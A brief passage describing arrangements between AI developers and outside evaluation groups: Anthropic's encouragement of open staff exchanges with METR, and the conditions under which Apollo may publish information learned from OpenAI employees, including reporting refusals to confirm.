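Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to METR's researchers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
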